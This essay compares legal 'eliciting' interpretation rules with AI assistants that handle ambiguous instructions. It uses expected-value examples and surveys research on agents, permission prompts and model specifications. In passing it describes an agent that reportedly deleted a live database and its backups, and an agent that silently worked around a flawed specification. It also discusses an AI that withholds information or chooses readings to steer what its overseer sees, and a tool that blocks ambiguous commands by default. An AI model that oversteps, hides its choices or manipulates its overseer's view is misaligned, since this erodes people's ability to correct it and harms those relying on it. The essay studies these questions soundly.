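*The Penalty Default Canon* (Baker and Krawiec, 2004) would spare gaps that legislators left by accident, because a penalty there would be futile. Elhauge's rules are most useful for these gaps, since a ruling can raise a question that the drafters never considered. Legislators who avoided a question on purpose may avoid it again after an eliciting ruling. Striking the provision down puts more pressure on them, but people who depend on it lose its protection until the legislature acts. Seidenfeld (2004), in *Pyrrhic Political Penalties*, replied that the public would lose.

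### When the court should fill the gap itself

A court may also have reason not to press the legislature. In *Bond v. United States and Information-Forcing Defaults*, Paul Stephan examines when this is so. Carol Anne Bond coated a romantic rival's mailbox with toxic chemicals. Local authorities declined to prosecute her, but federal prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it found no clear indication that Congress meant the statute to reach purely local crimes.

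In contracts, forced disclosure suits facts that one party already knows, while delegation to a judge or an arbitrator suits facts that nobody can know until later. Stephan points out that the two methods conflict on any one question, because a party who expects an arbitrator to fill the gap has less reason to disclose what it knows beforehand.

For statutes, Stephan would first ask whether the right answer depends on later events. If it does, Congress may have wanted the court to work it out. He thinks it did not in *Bond*, because many members of Congress have served in state politics and already understand how federal and state power fit together. In that case, he would have the court adopt the rule Congress would most likely want. He thinks Congress would usually leave local crimes to the states, so he defends the ruling as a good guess about its wishes. In Elhauge's terms, that makes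 the *Bond* presumption more like an estimating rule than an eliciting one.

Stephan reserves true penalties for failures in the legislative process. Congress often creates a legal duty without saying whether private people may sue to enforce it. Lawyers who would profit from the suits want a right to sue, while the businesses they would sue oppose one, so Congress can avoid offending either group by leaving the choice to judges. If courts refuse to infer a right to sue, Congress has to choose in public. But Stephan warns that judges who trust their own policy views over the legislature's can use a presumption to delay a law they dislike without declaring it unconstitutional.

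He criticises Elhauge, Kysar and others for blurring the line between rules that force disclosure in ways the parties themselves would welcome and penalties that society imposes because the parties' bargain harms others. This criticism seems only partly fair to Elhauge. An eliciting reading goes against the legislature's probable wishes in a given case, but Elhauge defends the rule because it serves those wishes over time, and a legislature might well accept it in advance for that reason.

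Stephan's point about delegation is harder for Elhauge to answer. Elhauge treats words such as "reasonable" as a sign that the legislature wants courts or agencies to develop the standard. A list of crops contains no such word, but its drafters may still have expected courts to fit new crops into it sensibly. If so, a judge who sends the hop growers back to the legislature is declining to do what the legislature intended her to do.

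### Asking the legislature openly

A judge could instead put the question to the legislature before deciding the case. Revolutionary France created a procedure for this, the *référé législatif* (reference to the legislature). The revolutionaries distrusted the old royal courts, which had obstructed reform, and wanted to keep judges from making law. Under a statute of August 1790, courts were to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. A second statute that year made a reference compulsory if the new high court had twice quashed a decision and a third court then decided the same way. The legislature then had to declare what the law meant.

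The procedure left the meaning of statutes with the legislature, as its designers intended, but it worked badly. Judges referred questions they could have settled, litigants waited, and legislators ended up deciding pending lawsuits. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, argued that legislators should make general rules and leave particular disputes to judges. Article 4 of the Code of 1804 ended voluntary references by exposing judges to possible prosecution if they refused to decide because the law was silent, obscure or insufficient. Compulsory references survived in altered forms until a statute of 1837 gave the high court final authority.

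A federal judge in the United States has no such procedure. She must decide the case before her, and a letter from a congressional committee could not settle what the law is, because Congress makes law only by passing a statute. She can, however, ask Congress for a new statute in her opinion.

The Supreme Court fairly often invites Congress to change the law, as Elhauge's count showed. The political scientists Lori Hausegger and Lawrence Baum, who studied these invitations in 1999, took them as evidence that justices care about getting the law right as well as about policy. A justice may feel bound to reach a result she would like Congress to change. If they are right, the Court has followed its best guess and added a request. Christiansen and Eskridge linked invitations, among other features, to later overrides, though justices may tend to issue them when Congress is already likely to act.

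The best-known recent request came from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in Lilly Ledbetter's case. Ledbetter had worked for years at a Goodyear tyre plant for less pay than men in the same job. In 2007 five justices held that she had complained too late, because the 180-day limit ran from each decision about her pay, not each pay cheque. Ginsburg read a summary of her dissent aloud in court and wrote that "the ball is in Congress' court". The House passed a bill that July, but its supporters in the Senate fell short of the 60 votes they needed in April 2008. It became law in January 2009, after an election had brought in a new President and a larger majority. Under the Act, each unequal pay cheque starts a new period for complaining.

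Ginsburg had told Congress what was wrong and how to fix it, but nobody can separate the effect of her dissent from the effect of the ruling. The ruling gave women's groups and unions a grievance to campaign on. If Ledbetter had won, and a dissenter had asked Congress to tighten the deadline, employers would have had the grievance instead. The case also shows that even a clear request backed by a strong campaign may not succeed until after an election.

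Robert Katzmann, a political scientist who became a federal appeals judge, promoted a less forceful way to prompt Congress. In his project, federal appeals courts send Congress opinions that reveal possible drafting faults, such as an ambiguous phrase or a missing effective date. The courts make no recommendations, and the project focuses on technical problems to stay out of political disputes. Its results have been modest. The lawyers who draft bills for Congress found the opinions useful as lessons, but the courts participated unevenly. Congress can learn of faults it didn't know about through the project, but nobody gains a new reason to spend time fixing them.

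A provocative ruling does give somebody that reason. It also filters the questions that reach the legislature, because hop growers who care little about the relief will not ask for an amendment. French judges had no such filter and sent the legislature too many questions. But the filter favours organised losers, and the burden falls on the person who lost the case.

A judge who can ask the legislature for a correction can still rule according to her best guess. In the hop case, she could grant the relief and tell the legislature that she was unsure. With the two-year delay, refusing was worth 0.76 and granting 0.63. Granting with a request would match refusing only if the request raised the share of wrong grants that the legislature corrects from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. Congress rarely overrides the Court, so a request in an opinion will seldom raise the share that much. But where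 even an unwelcome ruling has only a 10 per cent chance of correction, granting is the better choice even without a request, and adding one can only improve it.

Asking is better than provoking a correction if the legislature reliably answers. Suppose the judge grants the relief provisionally, asks the legislature, and always receives an answer within two years. The result is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90, well above the 0.76 for provoking a correction, and the grower doesn't have to lose his case just to get the legislature's attention. Provocation is worth considering only if the legislature would ignore more than about half of the requests that mattered, and would still respond to an angry losing party.

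## An AI that chooses readings to invite correction

A judge who is unsure what the legislature wants usually cannot ask it, but an AI system can often ask the person who instructed it. Suppose a shop manager tells an AI assistant to "clean up the customer records" and goes into a meeting. The database contains several hundred pairs of entries with the same name and street but different email addresses. She may want the assistant to delete the older entry in each pair as a duplicate. Or she may want it to correct spellings and postcodes but keep every entry, because some pairs could be a father and son who share a name.

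If the assistant deletes customers the manager wanted to keep, she may never find out, because she won't know to look for them. She will see any duplicates it wrongly keeps the next time she opens the list, and they will have done no harm. So even if the assistant thinks she is slightly more likely to want deletion, it has a reason to keep the duplicates. The manager is its overseer, meaning the person or body that instructs an AI system, or writes its rules, and can correct it. The assistant would be choosing a reading partly because its overseer is more likely to notice and correct it if it is wrong.

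Nobody appears to have proposed this as an AI version of Elhauge's eliciting rules. The comparison is based on his argument, but he does not make it in his work on statutes.

### A coding tool that reads rules strictly

The closest practical example comes from software development. Developers often give AI coding agents a file of standing instructions, such as "Use pnpm" (a program that installs packages of code). In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) describes a tool that turns such files into automatic checks and blocks any command that breaks a rule. The tool interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm", it blocks three rival programs everywhere in the project, even though a human reader might take the rule more narrowly.

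Sharma defends this by arguing that a developer can fix a wrong block by rewriting the rule or marking an exception, whereas a violation that the tool wrongly allows goes unnoticed and adds to the project's problems. Sharma also argues that blocking ambiguous cases forces the instructions to become more precise over time. This is very close to Elhauge's reasoning about canons, although Sharma draws on the computer security principle that a system should refuse an action when in doubt.

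The harm from wrong readings before they are corrected seems to have been tolerable. In a test on 300 programming tasks, agents using the tool solved 57.3 per cent, against 53.0 per cent for agents given only the instructions, and their final work broke the rules much less often. Human inspection found that about one in six of the violations the checks reported in existing code were not real. But the test did not measure whether developers respond to wrong blocks by clarifying their files, so there is no evidence yet that the tool elicits corrections. The tool also reads every ambiguous rule strictly, regardless of whether a wrong block is more likely to draw a correction in that case, which makes it similar to the minimal-effect rule that Elhauge rejected. It is more open than most courts, because each block names the rule that the tool is applying.

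### Four courses open to the assistant

The assistant can act on its best guess and delete the older entries. Agents often do something like this now. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 2,208 instructions from 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or clearing a cache. They varied how clearly each instruction named the action and its target, and whether a mistake would spread to shared systems. They tested five combinations of agent and model with confirmation prompts switched off. Where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-target errors, and the agents were only slightly less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be far-reaching.

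Instead of guessing, the assistant can ask whether the manager wants the duplicates deleted, and wait for her answer.

It can also show her a draft with the ambiguity marked, for example a list of the pairs it would merge and a note that some may be different people. A weaker version does the work and reports the doubtful choice afterwards. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compared two coding agents that received the same flawed specification and found that both worked around its three errors. One reported the errors, so the operator could correct the specification for later runs. The other worked around them silently, which left the specification wrong.

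Finally, the assistant can act on the eliciting reading by keeping the duplicates and waiting for the manager to object. An assistant may also keep them without intending to prompt an objection. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes cases in which a model chose the less risky meaning of an ambiguous verb without recognising that there was another, and calls this "safety-by-luck". In other cases, models took an ambiguous destructive verb literally and acted on it. An assistant follows an eliciting rule only if it has identified both readings and compared what would happen if each were wrong.

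### What each course is worth

The earlier condition for choosing an eliciting reading extends easily to the other courses. All the figures here are invented. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the manager wants the duplicates deleted. She would correct a wrong deletion 10 per cent of the time and wrongly kept duplicates 80 per cent of the time, and a quarter of the value is lost before any correction. These figures are the same as in the hop case. Asking gets the right answer 95 per cent of the time, but the interruption reduces the value by 0.05, where 1 is the value of having the records right from the start. With the draft, the manager can see the actual pairs and decides correctly 98 per cent of the time, but checking them reduces the value by 0.10.

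| Course | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, as the best guess | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Keep the duplicates, to invite correction | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Show a marked draft | 0.98 − 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Ask first | 0.95 − 0.05 | 0.90 |

The eliciting reading does better than the best guess, as it did for the judge, but asking does much better than either. The figure for asking is slightly too low because it assumes that nobody corrects mistakes that follow from a wrong answer. If the manager corrects them at the usual rates, the figure rises to 0.92.

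*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember their users' preferences, contains a similar model. An agent can accept a remembered preference, reject it, or ask, which carries a fixed penalty and sometimes yields a wrong answer. Asking is worthwhile when the penalty plus the answer's error rate is lower than the error rate of the best decision made without asking. In the records example, that sum is 0.10, and the best guess is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the overseer can correct mistakes afterwards, however, asking has to do better than the eliciting reading, which has an average loss of 0.24. The paper warns that its theorem is not evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

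The figures also count the interim harm from both readings as equal, which undervalues the eliciting reading in this case. If the duplicates do no harm before the manager notices them, a late correction loses nothing, and keeping them is worth 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88. If the assistant cannot restore a deleted entry, correcting a wrong deletion recovers nothing, and deleting is worth only 0.60. Asking is then just 0.02 better than keeping the duplicates.

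But in that version, ordinary caution is already a reason to keep the duplicates. The assistant should prefer a step it can undo to one it can't, even if it has never considered whether the manager will notice anything. To isolate the eliciting reason, suppose instead that the assistant would move the older entries to an archive, from which the manager could restore them with one click. Both mistakes are then about equally easy to undo, and keeping the duplicates is better only because the manager is more likely to notice them.

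In that case it is simpler for the assistant to tell her what it did. Suppose it archives the entries and reports this at the top of its reply, with a link to restore them. If the report raises the chance that she corrects a wrong deletion from 10 to 80 per cent, the best guess is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.84, which is more than the 0.76 for keeping the duplicates. A judge cannot make an unorganised group complain by describing the ruling clearly, but an assistant can often make either kind of mistake visible to the user. Once both are equally visible, it has no reason to depart from its best guess.

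### What would have to change for asking to lose

With the first set of figures, asking does worse than the eliciting reading if the loss from the interruption exceeds 0.19, nearly four times the original assumption. If the manager also corrects mistakes that follow from a wrong answer, the threshold rises to about 0.21.

Small jobs can easily reach that limit, because the burden of a question is measured as a share of what the job is worth. If a question takes a minute of the manager's time and the job would save her only four, that share is 0.25. An agent working overnight may also have to stop for eight hours to wait for an answer, and a long project may raise dozens of doubts in a day. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) therefore treats the timing of a question as part of its value, and cites earlier research on how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption.

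Recent methods build this trade-off into the agent. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent estimate how much a question would improve its decision and subtract the effort the question demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, scoring up to 1.36 points of utility higher when questions demanded a lot of effort.

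Asking can also do worse than the eliciting reading if the manager's answers are poor. With a penalty of 0.05 for asking, this happens when her answers are right less than 81 per cent of the time, or about 69 per cent if she also corrects later mistakes. Answers could be that poor when a person can judge only a concrete result. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't specify a brand until they saw the agent doing something they disliked. Likewise, the manager may not know what she thinks about duplicates in general, but may recognise at once that two supposed duplicates are different customers.

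Suppose the manager's answers to the general question are right only 65 per cent of the time. Asking is worth 0.60, or 0.74 with later corrections, and the eliciting reading is slightly better at 0.76. But the marked draft is still worth 0.88, because it gives her something concrete to judge before the assistant changes anything. So when an overseer can't answer in the abstract, the assistant has reason to show her a draft, and only rarely to act in order to be corrected. The eliciting reading is the best option only if a draft would fail too, as it might if the manager is away for a week or won't know which entries she needs until she sends out the Christmas catalogue.

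An assistant that guesses more accurately also has less need for an eliciting reading. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time and the models 88 per cent. With the original figures for the records, deleting is better than keeping once the assistant is more than about 70 per cent sure of its guess, and better than asking once it is about 89 per cent sure. An assistant as accurate as those models would therefore have no use for an eliciting reading and would gain very little by asking.

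However, when the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60 per cent of the time, the same figure assumed for the manager. They did well overall partly because most contracts resemble other contracts. An assistant that has seen many tidy databases may be confident that duplicates should be deleted, and be wrong about a shop that has a reason to keep them. The calculation works only if the assistant is less confident in such a case.

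### Earlier formal work on unclear objectives

Researchers used ideas from contract law and economics to think about AI systems well before assistants of this kind existed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, with a contract. Both are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, spelling out more of them takes effort, and some things that matter are too hard to describe or measure.

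Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. A human worker on the same terms would walk round the vase, because she knows that the law and social custom add unwritten terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict such implied terms. An assistant that could do this wouldn't delete a customer who has an unpaid order, however it interpreted "clean up". In Elhauge's terms, predicting implied terms is a way to improve the estimate of what the overseer wants.

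"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" comes close to the eliciting idea in its list of reasons why contracts have gaps. One reason, which it cites from Ayres and Gertner, is that a party may keep quiet to protect private information. The paper notes that this applies less obviously to AI, because people don't bargain with a machine over its reward function. It does not propose that a machine fill a gap in a way that makes its designer state a preference. It also warns that a machine that expects correction might withhold information to influence how people rewrite its goals. An assistant that chooses readings for the response they provoke raises a related worry, since it decides which of its mistakes the overseer sees.

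Later work has not developed this parallel very far. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still describes the implications of incomplete contracting for language models as underexplored. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws instead on the law of agency, which covers people who act on another's behalf. In its example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The paper concludes that the agent will have to interpret its instructions and use discretion, as human agents do.

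*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the value of letting a human decide. A robot is considering an action without knowing how much the human would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

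In the records example, suppose a wanted deletion is worth 1 and an unwanted one −1. Deleting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant announces the deletion and waits, the manager allows it only when she wants it, so waiting is worth 0.6. The gain of 0.4 over deleting at once comes from the unwanted deletions she stops.

The result depends on her choice reflecting what she wants. If she allowed or stopped the deletion at random, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and the assistant would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also derive a formula for a robot whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

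σ²*r* − |μ|*c*,

where *r* measures how strongly the human's approval rises with the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The more uncertain the robot is, the more it gains by waiting. A high chance of correction counts against waiting unless the corrections depend on what the human values. Similarly, Elhauge's argument assumes that the legislature overturns wrong readings and leaves right ones alone.

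The off-switch game supports showing a draft rather than acting on a reading and hoping for a complaint, because the human sees the proposed action before it happens. In a successor, *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI decides whether to act or ask, while the human decides whether to trust it or oversee it. The AI's instructions in that model favour asking when a task is ambiguous or an action may be irreversible.

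### Choosing questions, and actions, for what they reveal

In active reward learning, an AI system chooses its questions for what the answers will reveal about a person's goals. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the system selects the small set of reward functions that it expects to be most informative, and a designer picks the best one. The system expects a set to be informative if it cannot predict the designer's choice but the designer can choose without hesitation. In the records example, asking the manager whether two people may share an entry would be better than asking what a tidy database means to her, because she could easily answer the first question.

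*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), however, chooses questions that help the system find a good way to act, and ignores uncertainty that makes no difference to its behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, this method needs two questions where common methods need four. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the system choose the situation in which a person should demonstrate a whole task, based on the information it expects to gain.

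In one line of this work, a machine does act to draw a correction. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) describes an earlier method in which a robot generates the movements for which people's criticisms are expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. This is a precedent for choosing an action for the response it will bring. But the people in such a method are there to criticise the robot, so its movements are more like drafts than finished work that somebody relies on. Elhauge's rule matters most when the overseer may not respond.

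The closest recent model allows both questions and later corrections. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that lists several things the user might mean and weights them. It then simulates how the user would answer a question and how the user would react if it attempted the task immediately, and chooses the option with the higher net expected value. The user sets how much communication counts against an option by giving the assistant a word budget.

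They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, a version built on a small model asked up to 5.6 questions on average and scored about 0.55 out of 1 for correctness. When the user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong, it scored 0.56 to 0.57 with two to four questions and corrections combined. It had learned that an attempt followed by an easy correction was often as good as a question. The other methods became less efficient when corrections were possible.

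This qualifies the case for always asking, but it does not support eliciting readings. The simulated user was there to correct any answer that missed the point, so no kind of mistake was much more likely than another to go unnoticed. To save computation, the assistant also used a single estimate of the chance of correction for every action, which was one minus the weight of the likeliest meaning. In the records example, that chance would be 40 per cent for both a wrong deletion and a wrongly kept duplicate, so the assistant could never prefer a reading because its errors are easier to see. The general equations in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model do allow the user's response to depend on the action, which is most of what a formal eliciting rule would need. Someone would still have to estimate a separate chance of correction for each action and let some mistakes go uncorrected.

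### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

The most important difference is that an assistant can ask, so it doesn't need an eliciting reading in most of the cases where one would help a judge. It also has less excuse for guessing against its own estimate when it could message the manager, whereas the hop judge had to decide the case and had nobody to consult.

The manager's case is also much simpler than a legislature's. She can reverse a decision in a sentence, without a committee or a second chamber, so corrections are fast and take little effort. She usually has a single preference, or can form one, so much of Garrett's doubt about whether a legislature has a single preference before it votes doesn't apply. People in a company can still disagree, as when the sales team wants fewer entries and the lawyers want nothing deleted. The assistant doesn't have to estimate the strength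 of lobbies, but it does have to predict what the manager will notice.

On the other hand, the people who suffer from the mistake may have no way to correct it. The hop growers can go to the legislature, but a customer whose warranty record has vanished can't instruct the assistant, and may not learn of the loss until he needs a repair. The odds of correction then depend on what the manager can see rather than on who is harmed.

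An AI system may also apply the same reading in thousands of places at once. Suppose the managers of 10,000 shops give the same instruction, with the original odds. If every assistant deletes, 4,000 shops lose records they wanted, and 3,600 of them never put it right. If every assistant keeps the duplicates, 6,000 managers get the wrong result at first; 4,800 have to ask for a correction and 1,200 live with the clutter. A legislative override changes the law for everybody, but each manager's correction repairs only her own database unless the developer changes the system. Unlike a court, the developer could also ask a few hundred managers what they mean by "clean up" and use their answers to give every assistant a better best guess.

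An AI agent has less room than most courts to choose readings that invite correction, because it can do irreversible harm within seconds of reading an instruction. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent meant to be working in a test environment reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. Someone was certain to notice the deletion, but noticing it did not restore the data.

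An assistant that chose readings only to invite correction could even delete something people need. Suppose the manager says "delete the old list", and the assistant can't tell whether she means the list that the sales team uses every day or one that nobody has opened for a year. Someone will complain within minutes if it wrongly deletes the daily list, but the mistake may last indefinitely if it wrongly deletes the other. An assistant that considered only the odds of correction would therefore delete the daily list. With a reliable backup, this might even be the better choice according to the algebra, though no sensible manager would approve of the reasoning. Without a backup, deleting the daily list fails Elhauge's requirement that any harm before correction be tolerable, and the assistant should ask which list she means.

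## Whether overseers notice, correct and permit such readings

The case for keeping the shop's duplicates assumed that the manager would correct 80 per cent of those the assistant wrongly kept. If she corrected only about half, keeping them would be no better than acting on the best guess. An eliciting reading therefore works only if the overseer corrects most of the mistakes it produces. Records of how people use AI agents give some idea of whether overseers do this.

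### How often users step in

Much of the data comes from Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its use in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of its turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9 per cent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

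Experienced users also approved fewer actions individually. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step as they gain experience and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This explanation supports the case for eliciting readings, which rely on an overseer who objects when a result looks wrong.

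Many interruptions are not responses to mistakes, though. Anthropic had a Claude model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In about 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17 per cent they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. If the 32 per cent figure also applies to experienced users, they supply such context or corrections in roughly 3 per cent of turns.

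This correction rate looks far too low to justify an eliciting reading, but most turns probably contain nothing to correct. The relevant rate is the share of misreadings that users correct, which depends on how often the agent misreads them. Users correct about 58 per cent of misreadings if the agent misreads them in one turn in twenty, but only about 14 per cent if it does so in one turn in five. Elhauge faced the same gap in the evidence when he argued that a low overall rate of overrides could hide a high rate for eliciting rulings.

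The count also excludes users who let the agent finish and complain in their next message. A more serious problem for an eliciting rule is that the count does not distinguish between kinds of misreading, so it cannot show whether users are more likely to object to an agent that does too little than to one that does too much.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Still, an agent that asks this often has fewer occasions to choose a reading in order to provoke a correction.

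### What people catch in a permission prompt

A permission prompt shows the user a command and waits for approval before the agent runs it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one prompt whose text had become a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

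The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But low stakes do not easily explain why people caught less as a session went on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue". Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that the fatigue is real but points out that the automatic check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

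These results weaken the case for one alternative to an eliciting reading, in which the assistant asks the manager for permission to delete the older entries. If she stops only 13.6 per cent of the deletions she does not want, asking is worth about 0.68 on the earlier figures, even if the prompt takes none of her time. Keeping the duplicates, which is the eliciting reading, is worth 0.76. She would have to stop about 35 per cent of the unwanted deletions for asking to match it.

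Asking users to approve each command is a poor way to consult them, however. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of them may have changed their minds, and Anthropic does not report how many bad plans users approve. But the contrast with per-command prompts suggests that people pay more attention to a choice of approach than to one command among dozens. The assistant would do better to ask once whether the manager wants duplicates deleted, which is the kind of question meant in the earlier comparison.

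The automatic check also reduces the need for eliciting readings. It looks for irreversible or destructive actions and actions aimed outside the user's own systems, and its success rate did not fall in longer sessions. If the check stops more wrong deletions, it matters less if the manager overlooks them, and the assistant has less reason to keep the duplicates.

### How rule writers find their own mistakes

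An AI company that writes rules for its models resembles a legislature more than a shop manager does, because it cannot foresee most of the conversations its rules will govern and one amendment can change the result for everyone. In 2025, several research teams looked for unclear points in such rules.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from the law. The paper adapts 56 rules from the constitution, or list of principles, that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five AI models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of them.

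He and colleagues then had a model rewrite five rules that different methods of interpretation led a judge to read differently. The judge was a single AI model that applied each draft in twelve ways, most of them adapted from legal canons. The rewriting model looked for wording on which the twelve readings agreed. The measure of disagreement was entropy,

−Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of readings that reach verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts, the score is 0 if all twelve readings agree, about 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. On 5,000 conversations that the rewriting model had not seen, the average scores of the original rules ranged from 0.27 to 0.41. After revision, all five were below 0.10.

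One of the revisions shows how readers can come to agree without anyone learning what the rule writer wanted. The original rule said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule says that it must not "promote or condone" them. A reply about baking bread clearly satisfies the revised rule but does nothing to oppose torture. Whoever wrote the original may have wanted models to speak out against cruelty, or only to avoid encouraging it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues accept that consistent judgments do not guarantee that a rule matches its maker's intent, and that intent is what an eliciting rule is meant to reveal.

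They also found that the models usually leaned towards broad readings when not told how to interpret a rule. The models' judgments fitted least well with restrictive approaches, such as the canon against adding what a text leaves out. A developer who wanted a model to read rules strictly to prompt amendments would therefore have to work against this tendency.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for unclear rules on a much larger scale. They generated more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing bill. The researchers scored twelve models' replies from 0 to 6 for how strongly they favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the standard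 deviation of the scores. The models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. Three models judged whether the five models' replies followed it. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five. All five models failed the check in 0.7 per cent of cases where they disagreed little, and in 9.7 per cent of cases where they disagreed most. In some of these cases the rules conflicted, so that a model that answered a risky question breached a safety rule, while one that refused breached the rule to assume that users mean well.

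The judges also had trouble with the rules, with each pair agreeing on only about 70 per cent of replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such disagreements show rule writers where to add definitions, examples and answers for difficult cases. But disagreement cannot reveal a rule that every model misreads in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this refusal as a breach of the Spec's rule on presenting any point of view.

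For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review between 5 and 20 prompts each, rank four possible replies to each prompt and explain their rankings. A model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80 per cent of the time. The rankings differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

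Researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company published the work on 27 August 2025 and updated the Spec on 12 September. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list clearer wording on when a model should keep its instructions confidential and several other improvements based on public input.

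The participants were like voters in a poll, whose wishes count for Elhauge only if the legislative process would enact them. The internal reviewers decided what became a rule. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it may have misread some participants' views. But the reviewers could consult the people who knew what the existing rules meant, which a judge interpreting an old statute cannot do.

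None of these projects involved a model in public use acting on a reading that its developer probably did not want. The disagreements came up in tests, so no user was affected by a bad reading while the rule writers considered an amendment. A developer can also test for mistakes that users would never notice, which are the ones that give an agent its reason to choose an eliciting reading.

Tests do not show which gaps matter most, and no rule writer could work through 70,000 scenarios one by one. User complaints help identify the most important gaps, and developers receive these complaints without asking a model to misread anything. Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Spec changes as OpenAI collects feedback and finds new cases that need a rule.

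### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example of a misunderstood task that is very like the mistake the shop manager fears. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It must also respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it.

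In September 2025 OpenAI added two principles for agents. Under the first, an agent may act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and that scope covers its subgoals and costs as well as its actions. Under the second, it should prefer reversible actions, disclose irreversible ones and cause as little disruption as it can. The release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to either principle, though the August update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

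Other rules concern what the assistant tells the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of an earlier version of the spec, including "Do not lie", "Highlight possible misalignments" and an instruction to state assumptions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same.

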